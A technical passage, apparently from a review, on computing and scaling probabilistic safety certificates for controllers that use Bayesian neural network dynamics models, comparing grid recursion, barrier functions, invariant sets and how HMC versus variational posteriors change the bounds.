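On the cart-pole task, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure in each of ten training runs. It also handled a walking robot with 17 state coordinates and six controls, which is beyond most filters that compute their safe sets explicitly. But it first needs data from 30,000 interactions for the cart-pole and 4 million for the robot. Eisele and colleagues collected this data without safety constraints, replacing every second action with a random one, and counted failures only afterwards. A machine that must not crash would need another source for that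 data.

They also checked the assumption that the model is accurate where the members agree. For the first five models of one cart-pole run, they compared predicted and true next states on two slices of the state space, each a grid of 81 by 81 states with 32 actions per state. Wherever the members agreed closely enough, the error was below 0.01. The model was accurate over a considerably larger region than the limit on disagreement allowed, so the limit was cautious on these slices.

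This is direct evidence for the assumption behind UPSi's theorem, but it covers only one system, two slices and one step at a time. An error of 0.01 radians in the pole's angle, repeated in the same direction without correction, would use up the permitted 0.42 radians in 42 steps.

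## Extending certificates to more state dimensions and longer horizons

Certifying the four-dimensional puck took several hours on 90 processor cores. Many machines have more than four state variables, such as the simulated drone with 12 and the walking robot with 17, and each additional variable multiplies the computing time of the backward recursion. Longer horizons add far less computing time, but they can weaken the bound.

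### Counting the cells

Dividing each of $n$ state coordinates into $m$ intervals gives $m^n$ cells. The recursion computes one bound per cell and step, so a certificate over $N$ steps takes

$$N\,m^n$$

evaluations. Searching for a controller with $t$ candidate values for each of $c$ controls multiplies this by $t^c$.

For layouts v1 and v2, Wicker and colleagues list a 35 × 35 × 5 × 5 grid, or 30,625 cells, which requires 1.5 million evaluations over 50 steps. Certification took about 6 hours, or 540 core-hours, so each evaluation took about 1.3 core-seconds. The table applies this rate to larger grids.

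| State coordinates | Divisions | Cells | Time for 50 steps on 90 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35, 35, 5 and 5 | 30,625 | 6 hours (reported) |
| 8 | 5 each | 390,625 | 3 days |
| 12 | 5 each | 244 million | 5 years |
| 12 | 35 for six positions, 5 for six velocities | 29 trillion | 640,000 years |

The rate is only approximate because the listed grid describes the controller's table of actions, and certification may have used a different grid. Wicker and colleagues report roughly equal times for all three layouts, even though Zigzag's listed grid has only 5,625 cells.

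Synthesis took about 8 hours, although the formula has an extra factor of 100 for the 100 candidate pushes. If both computations covered the same cells and steps, scoring one push took about 1/75 as long as certifying a cell.

Faster code would help somewhat. With 500 sampled networks per evaluation and four forward passes for each, certifying the puck takes about 3 billion passes through a network of 554 weights. A modern graphics processor could do that arithmetic within minutes. But even a program 10,000 times as fast could handle at most five more dimensions in the same time, if each were divided into five intervals.

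More dimensions also loosen the bound, because the landing region overlaps more cells and the worst of them determines the credit. The puck's landing region overlaps between 9 and 64 cells. For a system with six positions and six velocities, the region would overlap between 729 and 262,144 cells.

### One-step results in 25 and 48 dimensions

Wicker and colleagues mention problems of more than 10 dimensions in the abstract of their 2021 study and a 25-dimensional car in the introduction, but they certify the car for only a single step. They explain that the number of cells makes it hard to certify that the car reaches a goal.

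The extended study certifies a generalised puck with up to 48 state dimensions, again one step at a time. The goal moves with the puck to guide it towards the final destination, and the computation covers only the cells that the puck can reach in one step. In 48 dimensions the bound was about 0.5. Wicker and colleagues state that certifying the whole state space is computationally infeasible for systems larger than the four-dimensional puck.

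The generalised puck has equal numbers of positions, velocities and pushes. If the 48 dimensions include the pushes, the state has 32 coordinates, and cutting off the noise at $\eta = 0.99$ limits the bound to 0.72. If all 48 are state coordinates, the limit is 0.62. In either case, more than half of the shortfall from 1 could come from cutting off the noise, and a larger $\eta$ would reduce that part.

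A one-step bound of 0.5 gives only a weak guarantee over a whole run. Chaining 20 such steps would require each certificate to cover every state in which the previous step can end, and the product of the bounds would still be only about one in a million.

The largest system with a reported bound on reaching a goal appears to be the ball robot of the 2021 study, which has eight state variables. Wicker and colleagues obtained good bounds for part of its state space by dividing only the coordinates that matter for safety. For the bound to hold, each cell must then span the full range of every undivided coordinate. This works for a variable with little influence on the motion, such as the direction of a sensor. If one of the puck's velocity coordinates were left undivided, with its range of 0.6, the next positions from a single cell would span

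$$0.02 + 0.35 \times 0.6 = 0.23,$$

or more than 11 cells.

### Larger networks

The size of the network affects the amount of computation much less, because interval propagation scales linearly with the number of weights. Wicker and colleagues could compute bounds for one step of the 12-dimensional puck using networks with up to 1,000 hidden units.

Depth mainly affects how tight the bound is. In the experiment with one to three hidden layers, drawing more weight samples raised the deepest network's average bound above the shallowest one's, at 1.5 times the running time. Halving the width of the puck's cells in every coordinate would multiply the running time by 16. When a deep network gets a low bound, it therefore makes sense to try more weight samples before a finer grid.

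### What additional steps do to the bound

For reach-avoid, if the controller applies the same rule at every step and each weight vector is assigned the bound of its worst landing cell, a longer horizon can only raise a cell's bound or leave it unchanged, because the puck has more time to reach the goal. The bound is lower for cells that are more steps away from the goal. For plain safety, the bound falls as the horizon grows, because each additional step is another chance to fail.

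The losses from the noise band, the uncovered posterior mass and the worst landing cell compound with each step. For a bound of 0.9 at 50 steps from the goal, their combined loss can be at most 0.2 per cent per step.

A shorter time step makes certification harder. If the puck's controller acts twice as often, a route of 25 steps becomes one of 50. The physical risk may be the same, but the certified bound loosens at each step, and there are now twice as many steps.

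Another problem arises when the puck moves too little in one step to leave its cell. With the stated widths of 0.02 in position and 0.08 in velocity, this happens in any cell outside the goal that contains a state with the puck at rest. The strongest push changes the velocity by only 0.07 per step, so the box that encloses the landing region always overlaps the cell itself. At step $N$ the cell's bound is 0. One step earlier, the landing box includes this 0, so the bound is 0 again, and the same happens at every earlier step. The cell's bound is therefore 0 for any horizon under any network that closely matches the puck's equations. If the velocity cells were 0.06 wide, the strongest push could move every state in the cell out of it.

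### Interval Markov decision processes

Algorithm 1 asks whether a whole landing region is good enough and gives no credit if it is not. An interval Markov decision process keeps more information. For each pair of cells, it stores a lower limit $l_j$ and an upper limit $u_j$ on the probability of moving from the current cell to cell $q_j$ under a given action. The new bound is the worst average that these limits allow:

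$$K_k(q) = \min_{p} \sum_j p_j\, K_{k+1}(q_j), \qquad l_j \le p_j \le u_j, \quad \sum_j p_j = 1.$$

The minimum is easy to compute. Give every cell its lower limit, then assign the remaining probability to the cells with the lowest bounds first, up to their upper limits. For example:

| Destination | Bound | Limits on the probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.55 |
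| Cell A | 0.8 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Obstacle | 0 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 |

The result is $0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.87$. Without the upper limits, the remaining 0.40 would all go to the obstacle and the bound would be 0.58. For a BNN, the lower limits could come from weight boxes that send the whole cell to the destination, and the upper limits from the 2023 extension by Wicker, Patane and co-authors.

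The model still has $m^n$ cells and now also needs limits on the transition probability between each pair of cells. The v1 grid has 938 million such pairs for each action. A factored model has the same number of starting cells but needs fewer limits because it treats the coordinates separately. If the noise is independent across coordinates, the probability of landing in a cell from a given state is the product of one probability per coordinate. The v1 grid then needs $35+35+5+5 = 80$ pairs of limits per starting cell, or 2.45 million across all starting cells.

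Factoring works for a single network but not directly for a BNN, because the BNN's output coordinates share the same uncertain weights. Suppose half of the networks in the posterior predict that the puck moves up and right, and the other half predict that it moves down and left. Each coordinate has a probability of 0.5 for either direction, so multiplying the coordinate probabilities gives "up and left" a probability of 0.25, although no network predicts it. If HMC supplies a list of networks, one can build a factored model for each and average their bounds at every step, but this takes 500 models instead of one.

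For neural dynamics, Wicker and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Adams and co-authors that certifies temporal-logic formulae, a class of specifications that includes reach-avoid. They note that the method covers only standard networks with additive Gaussian noise.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function gives a bound over many steps without a backward recursion. It is a nonnegative function $B$ of the state that is at most $\lambda$ on the starting set and at least 1 on every unsafe state. From any safe state, the expected value of $B$ after one step exceeds its current value by at most $\beta$.

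Follow a run until it becomes unsafe or has taken $N$ steps, and record $B$ at that point. Its expected value is at most $\lambda + \beta N$. Unsafe runs end with a value of at least 1 and the others with at least 0, so the probability of becoming unsafe is at most $\lambda + \beta N$. Hence

$$P_{\text{safe}} \ge 1 - (\lambda + \beta N).$$

The bound loses at most $\beta$ per step. It applies to safety only, and a system that stands still for ever may satisfy it.

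Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, search for barriers among polynomials of degree 4. They require certain expressions to be sums of squares, which can't be negative, so that a convex solver can find the barrier's coefficients. They enclose the network between two linear functions within each region of a partition. The method applies to a single network with fixed weights and Gaussian noise.

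A polynomial of degree 4 has 210 coefficients in 6 variables and 1,820 in 12, so the number of coefficients grows much more slowly than the number of cells. The partition can also be coarse. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with six state coordinates, the partition had at most 288 regions, which is equivalent to fewer than three divisions per coordinate. But a coarse partition can leave the bound close to zero.

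| System | State coordinates | Hidden layers × units | Regions | Certified safety | After adding controls | Minutes to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 480 | 0.995 | not needed | 0.4 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 × 64 | 480 | 0.788 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 480 | 0.124 | 0.951 | 0.4 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.492 | 0.951 | 6.3 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 960 | 0.375 | 0.998 | 17.7 |
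| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.599 | 0.985 | 224.7 |
| Wheeled robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 171.4 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0.088 | 0.951 | 25.6 |

The certified values fit the formula only for $N = 1$. For one three-layer pendulum model with 120 regions, for instance, Mazouz and colleagues report $\beta = 0.388$ and a bound of 0.597, whereas two steps would allow at most 0.224. The one-layer pendulum has $\beta = 0.005$, so its barrier still guarantees about 0.75 after 50 steps but nothing after 200. (A barrier optimised for the longer horizon might do better.)

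The controls in the table are extra inputs that the method adds to the closed loop. They steer the state towards the minimum of $B$, but only in regions where $\beta$ would otherwise be too large. In the cases above where controls were needed, $\beta$ fell to $10^{-6}$, so a thousand further steps would lower the bound by only 0.001. These systems are very different but have the same $\beta$, which suggests a limit set in the solver. Checking for such a limit would be worthwhile before relying on the bound over a long horizon.

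Polynomial barriers restrict the search to a small class of functions. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) instead trains a neural network as the barrier and uses bound propagation to check the barrier conditions. It reports certificates often orders of magnitude larger than those of existing methods. Since probabilities can't exceed 1, a hundredfold improvement means the earlier bound was at most 0.01. The paper addresses stochastic systems in general and doesn't include a posterior over the weights of a dynamics model.

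One could extend barriers to a BNN whose posterior is a list of networks. Use the same $B$ for all of them, and let $\beta_w$ be the value of $\beta$ that network $w$ requires. Then

$$P_{\text{safe}} \ge 1 - (\lambda + \bar\beta N),$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average of the $\beta_w$. This holds under both sampling schemes. With weights drawn once, it follows from averaging the networks' separate bounds. With weights redrawn at every step, it follows from averaging the condition on the expected value of $B$. A proof of this kind would avoid the gap between $P_{\text{step}}$ and $P_{\text{traj}}$.

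However, the shared bound can be weak. In the noise-free drift example, where $x_{k+1} = x_k + w$ and the unsafe set starts at 1, let $B(x)$ be $x$ clipped to $[0, 1]$. A network with positive drift requires $\beta_w = w$, and one with negative drift requires 0. The average is 0.04, so after 25 steps the shared bound is only 0.003. For fixed weights, replacing negative bounds with 0 for each network before averaging raises the result to 0.58. The true safety probability is 0.655. Barriers therefore seem better suited to per-trajectory sampling.

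### Invariant sets and safe weights

A proof that no trajectory can leave a safe set certifies safety over an infinite horizon. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, give such proofs for loops where the BNN is the controller and the dynamics are known and noise-free. They argue that even a 99.9 per cent probability of safety is too low for a vehicle produced in the millions, and that simulations can only cover a finite time.

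A Gaussian posterior gives every weight vector some probability, so the controller can produce extreme actions and is usually unsafe. Lechner and colleagues therefore look for a box of weights around the posterior mean, with the same half-width for every weight, within which the closed loop is always safe. To prove safety, they need a set of states that contains all starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the system cannot leave under any weights from the box.

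They train a second neural network to classify states as inside or outside such a set. A constraint solver then searches for a counterexample, such as a state inside the set that some weights in the box would take outside it. If it finds one, they add it to the training data and retrain the classifier. The proof is complete when the solver proves that no counterexample exists.

The solver has to handle products of unknown weights and unknown unit outputs, which earlier made mixed-integer programs hard to apply to BNNs. Lechner and colleagues use the fact that the output $z$ of a ReLU unit is never negative. If a weight lies between $\mu - \epsilon$ and $\mu + \epsilon$, its product with $z$ can take exactly the values from

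$$(\mu-\epsilon)\,z \quad \text{to} \quad (\mu+\epsilon)\,z,$$

and both limits are linear in $z$. Inputs can be negative, so they split each one into a positive and a negative part. The resulting constraints are exact for the box, but solving them is expensive. The networks are also small: Wicker and colleagues compare them to their own networks with 12 units per layer.

Once the proof succeeds, the controller rejects any weights outside the box, which guarantees safety. The guarantee holds even if the controller redraws its weights at every step, because the set is invariant for every sequence of weights from the box. Rejecting whole weight vectors would be slow for a large network, since almost every draw has some weight outside its interval. If the weights are independent, the controller can redraw only the weights that fall outside their intervals and get the same distribution.

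Rejecting weight vectors is legitimate for a controller because an engineer may choose how it behaves. When the BNN describes the plant, the real plant may still behave as a discarded weight vector predicts. For a noise-free plant, a similar proof would therefore only show that $P_{\text{traj}}$ is at least the posterior mass of the box, as in the method of Leung and Paré.

### Propagating the state distribution forwards

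A backward recursion covers every starting state, including many that the system may never visit. If the starting state or its distribution is known, one can instead follow the probability forwards and compute only where the system goes. However, the exact distribution soon has no usable formula, as with the first two steps of the puck.

One remedy approximates the state distribution by a finite mixture of Gaussians and bounds the error. It first replaces the current distribution with a finite list of weighted points. From each point, a list of 500 networks with Gaussian noise predicts exactly 500 Gaussians, so the distribution of the next state is again a Gaussian mixture. The method then replaces this mixture with another list of points and repeats. Because it averages over the networks at every step, the result approximates $P_{\text{step}}$. Approximating $P_{\text{traj}}$ would require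 following each network separately.

We can measure the error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Passing both distributions through the same transition law can't increase this difference. If each replacement changes the next distribution by at most $e$, the error after $N$ steps is therefore at most $Ne$. The bound extends to reach-avoid problems if runs that reach the goal or become unsafe stop there and are counted separately.

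Keeping $e$ small requires many points. If a point represents states whose predictions differ from its own by up to $0.1\sigma$, the simplest bound gives $e = 0.04$, which adds up to 0.8 over 20 steps.

The Wasserstein distance measures the error in the approximate state distribution by how far probability has to move on average to turn it into the true one. If this distance is $d$, then for any margin $r$ the true probability of being in the obstacle is at most the approximate probability of being within $r$ of it, plus $d/r$. A distance of 0.001 and a margin of 0.02 therefore add 0.05 to the bound. A stabilising controller makes a long horizon much easier to certify. If the closed loop brings neighbouring states together by a factor of 0.95 at every step, the accumulated error never exceeds 20 times the one-step error, whereas if it separates them by a factor of 1.1, an initial error grows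 more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. With $n$ state dimensions, halving the error from replacing a distribution with points takes roughly $2^n$ times as many points, or 16 times as many in four dimensions and 4,096 in twelve.

One can also propagate a set of states without assigning probabilities to them. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* evaluates this approach in up to 72 dimensions. Its tool, DiffReach, describes the reachable set by linear functions of the starting state and time, plus an interval for the remaining error. In 72 dimensions, this description uses 5,256 linear coefficients, whereas a grid that splits each coordinate in two would have $2^{72}$ cells. The method applies to a single network with bounded uncertainty, and for planning it follows a fixed sequence of actions from a small box of starting states.

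One could use such a tool with a BNN by drawing networks from the posterior and verifying each one, as in the hybrid method, but each verification must keep its sets small enough over the whole horizon. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability the central obstacle even for known dynamics with a fixed neural controller. Existing solvers either can't handle large networks or lose too much precision.

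## How the certificate depends on the approximate inference method

A certificate holds for only one posterior, so the choice of inference method can change the bound. To see how much, Wicker and colleagues learned the puck's dynamics on layout v1 once with HMC and once with VI.

### Higher bounds from a narrower posterior

| Controller | Inference | Simulated success | Average lower bound | Share of cells above 0 | Average bound in those cells |
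|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | VI | 0.832 | 0.399 | 0.696 | 0.57 |
| Learned | HMC | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 | 0.33 |
| Synthesised | VI | 1.00 | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.90 |
| Synthesised | HMC | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.98 |

For the learned controllers, the average bound was 1.88 times as high with VI as with HMC. VI's epistemic uncertainty, measured as the variance of the predictions, was 5 to 10 times lower. Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher bound to VI's tendency to understate uncertainty. VI's advantage disappeared after synthesis, which favours actions that work under most of the posterior.

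This effect can be strong. Suppose the puck has to land within 0.02 of the middle of a gap, and the networks' predictions are normally distributed around that point. With a standard deviation of 0.015, 82 per cent of the predictions land in the gap, compared with 99.9 per cent if the standard deviation is 2.5 times smaller. Over ten such steps, with the weights redrawn at each step, the success probability is 0.13 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

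Less spread can also lower the bound. If the average prediction is 0.03 from the middle of the gap, the wide posterior still puts 25 per cent of its mass in the gap, while the narrow one puts only 5 per cent there. An overconfident posterior therefore raises the bound for controllers that succeed under the average network and lowers it for those that fail. People mostly certify controllers that already work on the model, so overconfidence will usually raise the bound.

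With a Gaussian posterior, the weight boxes add to this effect, since they are easier to certify when the posterior is narrow.

### What else differed between the two runs

The two runs differed in more than their inference method. Each run updated its model and controller as it collected data, so by the end the runs had different data, controllers and posteriors. Refitting both posteriors on one shared data set and certifying each learned controller under both would separate these effects.

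The main text describes standard VI, but according to the appendix, the experiments labelled "VI" used Stochastic Weight Averaging Gaussian (SWAG). SWAG fits a Gaussian to weights collected during training (*A Physics-Aware Variational Graph Autoencoder for Joint Modal Identification with Uncertainty Quantification*, 2026), whereas standard VI looks for the Gaussian closest to the posterior. Wicker and colleagues also note that SWAG has no prior over the weights, while their HMC model does.

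SWAG's spread depends on how far the optimiser wanders. For a single weight with a quadratic loss of curvature $a$, a learning rate $h$ and gradient noise of variance $g^2$, the long-run variance of the weight is about

$$\frac{h\,g^2}{2a}.$$

Halving the learning rate therefore halves the variance without any new data.

SWAG can also miss uncertainty entirely. In the earlier example with two weights, the data contain no information about $w_2$, so the gradient for $w_2$ is always zero. The optimiser never moves it, and SWAG gives it a variance of zero. A certificate would then treat $w_2$ as known exactly.

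SWAG also needs enough weight snapshots. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), which studies how Bayesian deep learning benchmark results vary between random seeds, left SWAG out of its main analysis because the method often collected too few snapshots on small data sets.

### Training time and training loss

Wicker and colleagues trained VI models on v1 for 10, 50, 250 and 1,500 epochs (passes through the data) and compared their ten-step predictions with the true trajectory. The predictions were far off after 10 epochs, and the error was much smaller but still considerable after 50. After 250 and 1,500 epochs, the predictions were close to the true trajectory. The synthesised controllers and their bounds improved along with the fit.

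In this experiment, the bound was higher when the model was more accurate. But longer training may also have narrowed SWAG's Gaussian, particularly if the learning rate fell over time. One could isolate the effect of the Gaussian's spread on the bound by keeping the average network and rescaling only the variances.

The training loss also matters. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) trained a dynamics model with a Gaussian on only the last layer's weights, comparing different losses from the same starting weights on 18 systems. The usual loss scores each one-step prediction by its log-likelihood. Losses that instead scored whole trajectory segments and penalised large errors only linearly gave substantially better long-run predictions, in accuracy and in the distribution of outcomes.

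One reason is that a single large error can inflate the noise estimate under the log-likelihood. In a certificate, this would widen the noise band and lower the bound. But the study compares losses and doesn't include HMC. The recent comparisons of HMC with VI below use other kinds of data, so the v1 experiment remains the most direct evidence for dynamics models.

### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

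VI is systematically biased because it searches only a restricted family of distributions (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026). Mean-field VI uses the most common family, in which all weights are independent Gaussians.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved what this family can't represent in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Let $p$ and $q$ be two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and let $r$ be a point between them that is closer to the origin than either. Then

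$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)],$$

whatever means and variances the weights have. The same holds on lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles. If the standard deviation of a prediction is 0.002 in two clusters of data on either side of the origin, it can be at most 0.0028 between them, however wide the gap.

The output layer gives a partial explanation. With the first layer fixed, the variance of the output is

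$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\, z_i(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $z_i$ is the output of hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ its output weight and $b$ the output bias. Each term is convex along a line, so the sum can't rise in the middle and fall towards both ends. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and allow such a rise, but mean-field VI rules them out. For dropout that leaves the inputs untouched, Foong and colleagues proved that the variance between two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points.

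They also fitted networks with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points in a plane. HMC closely matched exact inference for the corresponding infinitely wide network, and both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field VI and dropout often gave standard deviations about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. The underestimates between the clusters would inflate a certificate's bound where there are no data.

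Foong and colleagues proved that, with two hidden layers, mean-field Gaussians can approximate any continuous mean and variance function. But the posteriors they fitted still lacked uncertainty between clusters of data, even when the optimisation started from one that had it. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a mean-field network with three hidden layers did show clear uncertainty between clusters, though less than HMC.

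Standard tests may not reveal the failures of mean-field variational inference (VI). *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that mean-field VI performed well on a standard set of regression tasks but could fail catastrophically on test points between separate regions of training data.

The error can also affect which data a model gets. Foong and colleagues repeatedly added the candidate point with the largest predictive variance to a training set from a ship's propulsion system. Compared with choosing points at random, this reduced the final error from 0.12 to 0.04 with exact inference in the infinitely wide network, but raised it from 0.15 to 0.94 with mean-field VI and one hidden layer, because the chosen points left out whole clusters that lay between others. A puck that explored wherever its model was uncertain could leave gaps in its data unexplored in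 the same way.

None of this fully explains the v1 result, since the puck's network has sigmoid units and SWAG is not mean-field VI.

### When HMC understates uncertainty

HMC proposes a new weight vector by simulating a particle moving through weight space in small "leapfrog" steps, then accepts or rejects the proposal. If the chain stays in one part of the posterior, its samples are too similar, and a certificate based on them is too high.

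*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) studied these posteriors in image and text classifiers, using 512 specialised processors. Running inference on one image data set took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training. A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still treats such runs as the reference for other methods.

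Izmailov and colleagues checked the chains by comparing the variance across chains with the variance within each one. The ratio should be close to 1. It was below 1.1 for 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on images and 98 per cent on text, but very large for some individual weights, so the chains agreed on most predictions without covering the same weights. Izmailov and colleagues caution that one can never be sure a chain has converged, because it may have missed a region that holds most of the posterior.

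For v1, Wicker and colleagues discarded 25 samples, kept 500 and took 10 leapfrog steps per sample, compared with about 70,000 steps in the image experiment. Ten steps may be enough if they cover enough distance. Izmailov and colleagues recommend a distance of $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation, which is about 0.42 for the puck's network. If the learning rate of 0.05 in the appendix is the initial size of a leapfrog step, ten steps cover 0.5.

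But thousands of transitions may have made the puck's posterior much narrower than its prior. Steps of 0.05 could then be too large, and the sampler would reject most proposals and repeat the same network many times. The settings in the appendix include neither an acceptance rate nor a comparison between chains, and both would be easy to add.

HMC is sometimes more overconfident than mean-field VI. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) used both methods to fit 500 noisy points from a curve. HMC predicted the curve more accurately but understated the uncertainty much more, possibly because the chains mixed poorly. Outside the range of the training data, HMC's intervals almost never contained the true curve.

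Mean-field VI failed differently, returning the prior's predictions regardless of the data when the hidden layer had 1,000 or more sigmoid units. A certificate based on that posterior would be close to zero. Either method can therefore give the higher bound, depending on the architecture and settings, so the ranking in the v1 experiment doesn't hold in general.

### The prior, the noise variance and the temperature

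The prior matters most where there are no data. Wicker and colleagues gave each weight in the HMC model twice the variance that a standard rule for initialising networks prescribes. If the data are not rescaled, the network's prediction of the puck's next position under this prior alone has a standard deviation of about 1, which is 50 times the width of a cell. The bound should therefore be close to zero in an unexplored region where the data do not constrain the prediction.

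Izmailov and colleagues found that predictive performance changed little over a wide range of prior variances. But most of their test images and texts resembled the training data, so this is weak evidence about how much the prior variance matters when a controller enters unexplored states.

Assuming a smaller noise variance $\sigma^2$ usually raises the bound in two ways. It gives each transition more weight, which narrows the posterior, and it narrows the noise band in the backward recursion.

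Wicker and colleagues give no value for $\sigma$ and describe the likelihood only as a mean squared error loss. If that loss is a negative log-likelihood, summing the squared error over all transitions implies $\sigma = 0.71$, while averaging it over 7,500 transitions implies $\sigma = 61$. Even with $\sigma = 0.71$, the noise band would extend 1.8 units to each side, about 90 cell widths, which is too wide for any useful bound. Either the code scales the loss or the certificates use a different $\sigma$ from the inference, and readers need to know which.

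Some researchers also sharpen the posterior deliberately. A tempered posterior has the form

$$p_T(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \big(p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T},$$

and a temperature $T$ below 1 makes it narrower. If the posterior is Gaussian, $T$ multiplies every variance, so a temperature between 0.1 and 0.2 would produce the same 5- to 10-fold reduction as switching from HMC to VI on v1.

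Earlier work had suggested that Bayesian networks need such "cold" posteriors to predict well. Izmailov and colleagues traced the effect largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. In their text experiment, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood. In VI, the weight on the term that keeps the posterior near the prior acts similarly to $T$, and Brunzema and colleagues treat it as a tunable setting. Tuning this weight may well improve predictions, but a certificate should state its value, since otherwise someone could raise the bound just by changing it.

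### How far a change of posterior can move the probability

Suppose two posteriors differ by $\tau$ in total variation, so that the probabilities they give to any set of weight vectors differ by at most $\tau$. Under per-trajectory sampling, the reach-avoid probability is an average over the posterior of numbers between 0 and 1. Switching posteriors therefore changes it by at most $\tau$. Under per-step sampling, one can switch the posterior for one of the $N$ draws at a time, and each switch changes the probability by at most $\tau$. Together this gives

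$$\big|P_{\text{traj}} - P'_{\text{traj}}\big| \le \tau, \qquad \big|P_{\text{step}} - P'_{\text{step}}\big| \le N\tau,$$

where the prime marks the second posterior. If $K = 0.9$ under the approximate posterior and $N = 20$, a $\tau$ of 0.01 still guarantees 0.7 under the exact posterior with per-step sampling. A $\tau$ of 0.045 guarantees nothing.

VI works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ instead of total variation. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

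$$\tau \le \sqrt{D/2},$$

with $D$ in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A divergence of 0.02 nats gives a $\tau$ of at most 0.1, and 2 nats give a limit of 1, which excludes nothing. Over several independent draws the divergences add up, so the per-step probabilities differ by at most $\sqrt{ND/2}$. For ten steps at 0.02 nats this is 0.32, whereas $N\tau$ would already be 1.

With 554 weights, 0.02 nats is a very strict requirement. Suppose the exact posterior consists of independent Gaussians, and the approximation has the right means but makes every standard deviation too small by a fraction $\delta$. The divergence is then about $554\,\delta^2$, so $\delta$ can be at most 0.6 per cent. An error of 10 per cent gives 5.7 nats and therefore no guarantee, but if the output is linear in the weights, the same error changes the distribution of one output coordinate by only 0.05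 in total variation.

Comparing HMC and VI by their distributions over weights is uninformative, because VI's Gaussian gives probability zero to any set of 500 points, so the total variation between the two is always 1. It is better to compare their predictions. Under per-step sampling, the posterior matters only through the distribution of the next state, so $\tau$ can be the largest total variation between the two predictive distributions over all permitted states, with actions chosen by the controller. This value is never larger than the total variation between the weight distributions.

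Izmailov and colleagues measured such differences for image classifiers, averaged over the test images:

| Compared with HMC | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Another HMC chain | 0.074 | 0.133 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 0.099 | 0.194 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 0.115 | 0.220 |
| Mean-field VI | 0.136 | 0.245 |
| Single network | 0.190 | 0.334 |

The first row compares one chain with two others combined. Dynamics models may behave differently, and a certificate needs the largest difference, not the average. But if $\tau$ were 0.136, the limit $N\tau$ would exceed 1 after eight steps. If $\tau$ were 0.074, the difference between HMC chains, the limit would exceed 1 after fourteen. The differences also grew on corrupted images, which are less like the training data.

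The divergence from the exact posterior is rarely known. For an approximation $q$,

$$D\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big) = \ln p(\mathcal{D}) - \mathcal{L}(q).$$

VI maximises the evidence lower bound $\mathcal{L}(q)$, which one can compute or estimate. But computing $p(\mathcal{D})$ requires the same integral over all 554 weights that makes exact inference intractable. One can therefore tell that the approximation is improving, but not how far it remains from the exact posterior.

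If the predictions of two approximations differ by 0.3 in total variation, at least one of them is 0.15 or more away from the exact result. Even if they agree, both may have missed the same part of the posterior.

### What a careful report would vary

Since the available theory rarely gives a useful limit, one has to recompute the bound under several posteriors. The data set and the controller should stay the same throughout, and so should $\sigma$, unless one wants to measure its effect. The natural candidates are HMC, mean-field VI and SWAG. Each should be identified by name and, where the method has a prior, run with at least one wider and one narrower prior.

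The experiments also need to be repeated with different random seeds, because one chain or one training run may be unusual. The table for v1 gives one number per method and controller, without showing how much it would vary between runs. The difference of 0.027 between the synthesised controllers could easily be due to chance.

Drawing more samples in HMC changes the posterior that the certificate covers, while drawing more in Algorithm 1 improves the search for weight boxes under a fixed Gaussian posterior. In the earlier test with three hidden layers, extra draws raised the average bound by more than 0.187, the gap between VI and HMC for the learned controllers. One should therefore increase the number of draws until the bound stops rising before attributing a difference to the inference method.

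A full comparison of three methods, three priors and five seeds would take 45 certificates, or about 11 days at 6 hours each. Changing one setting at a time from a baseline would take nine certificates (the baseline, two other methods, two other priors and four other seeds), or 54 hours. The report should give all nine bounds for each starting region. If it gives only one, it should give the lowest, which holds under all nine posteriors, whereas the highest may come from the most overconfident posterior.

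## Testing whether the model's uncertainty can be trusted

Nine certificates under nine posteriors can all share a mistake, because each checks the controller only against a learned model. Finding such a mistake requires measurements from the real system, which can test three properties.

### One step, a whole run and the certified event

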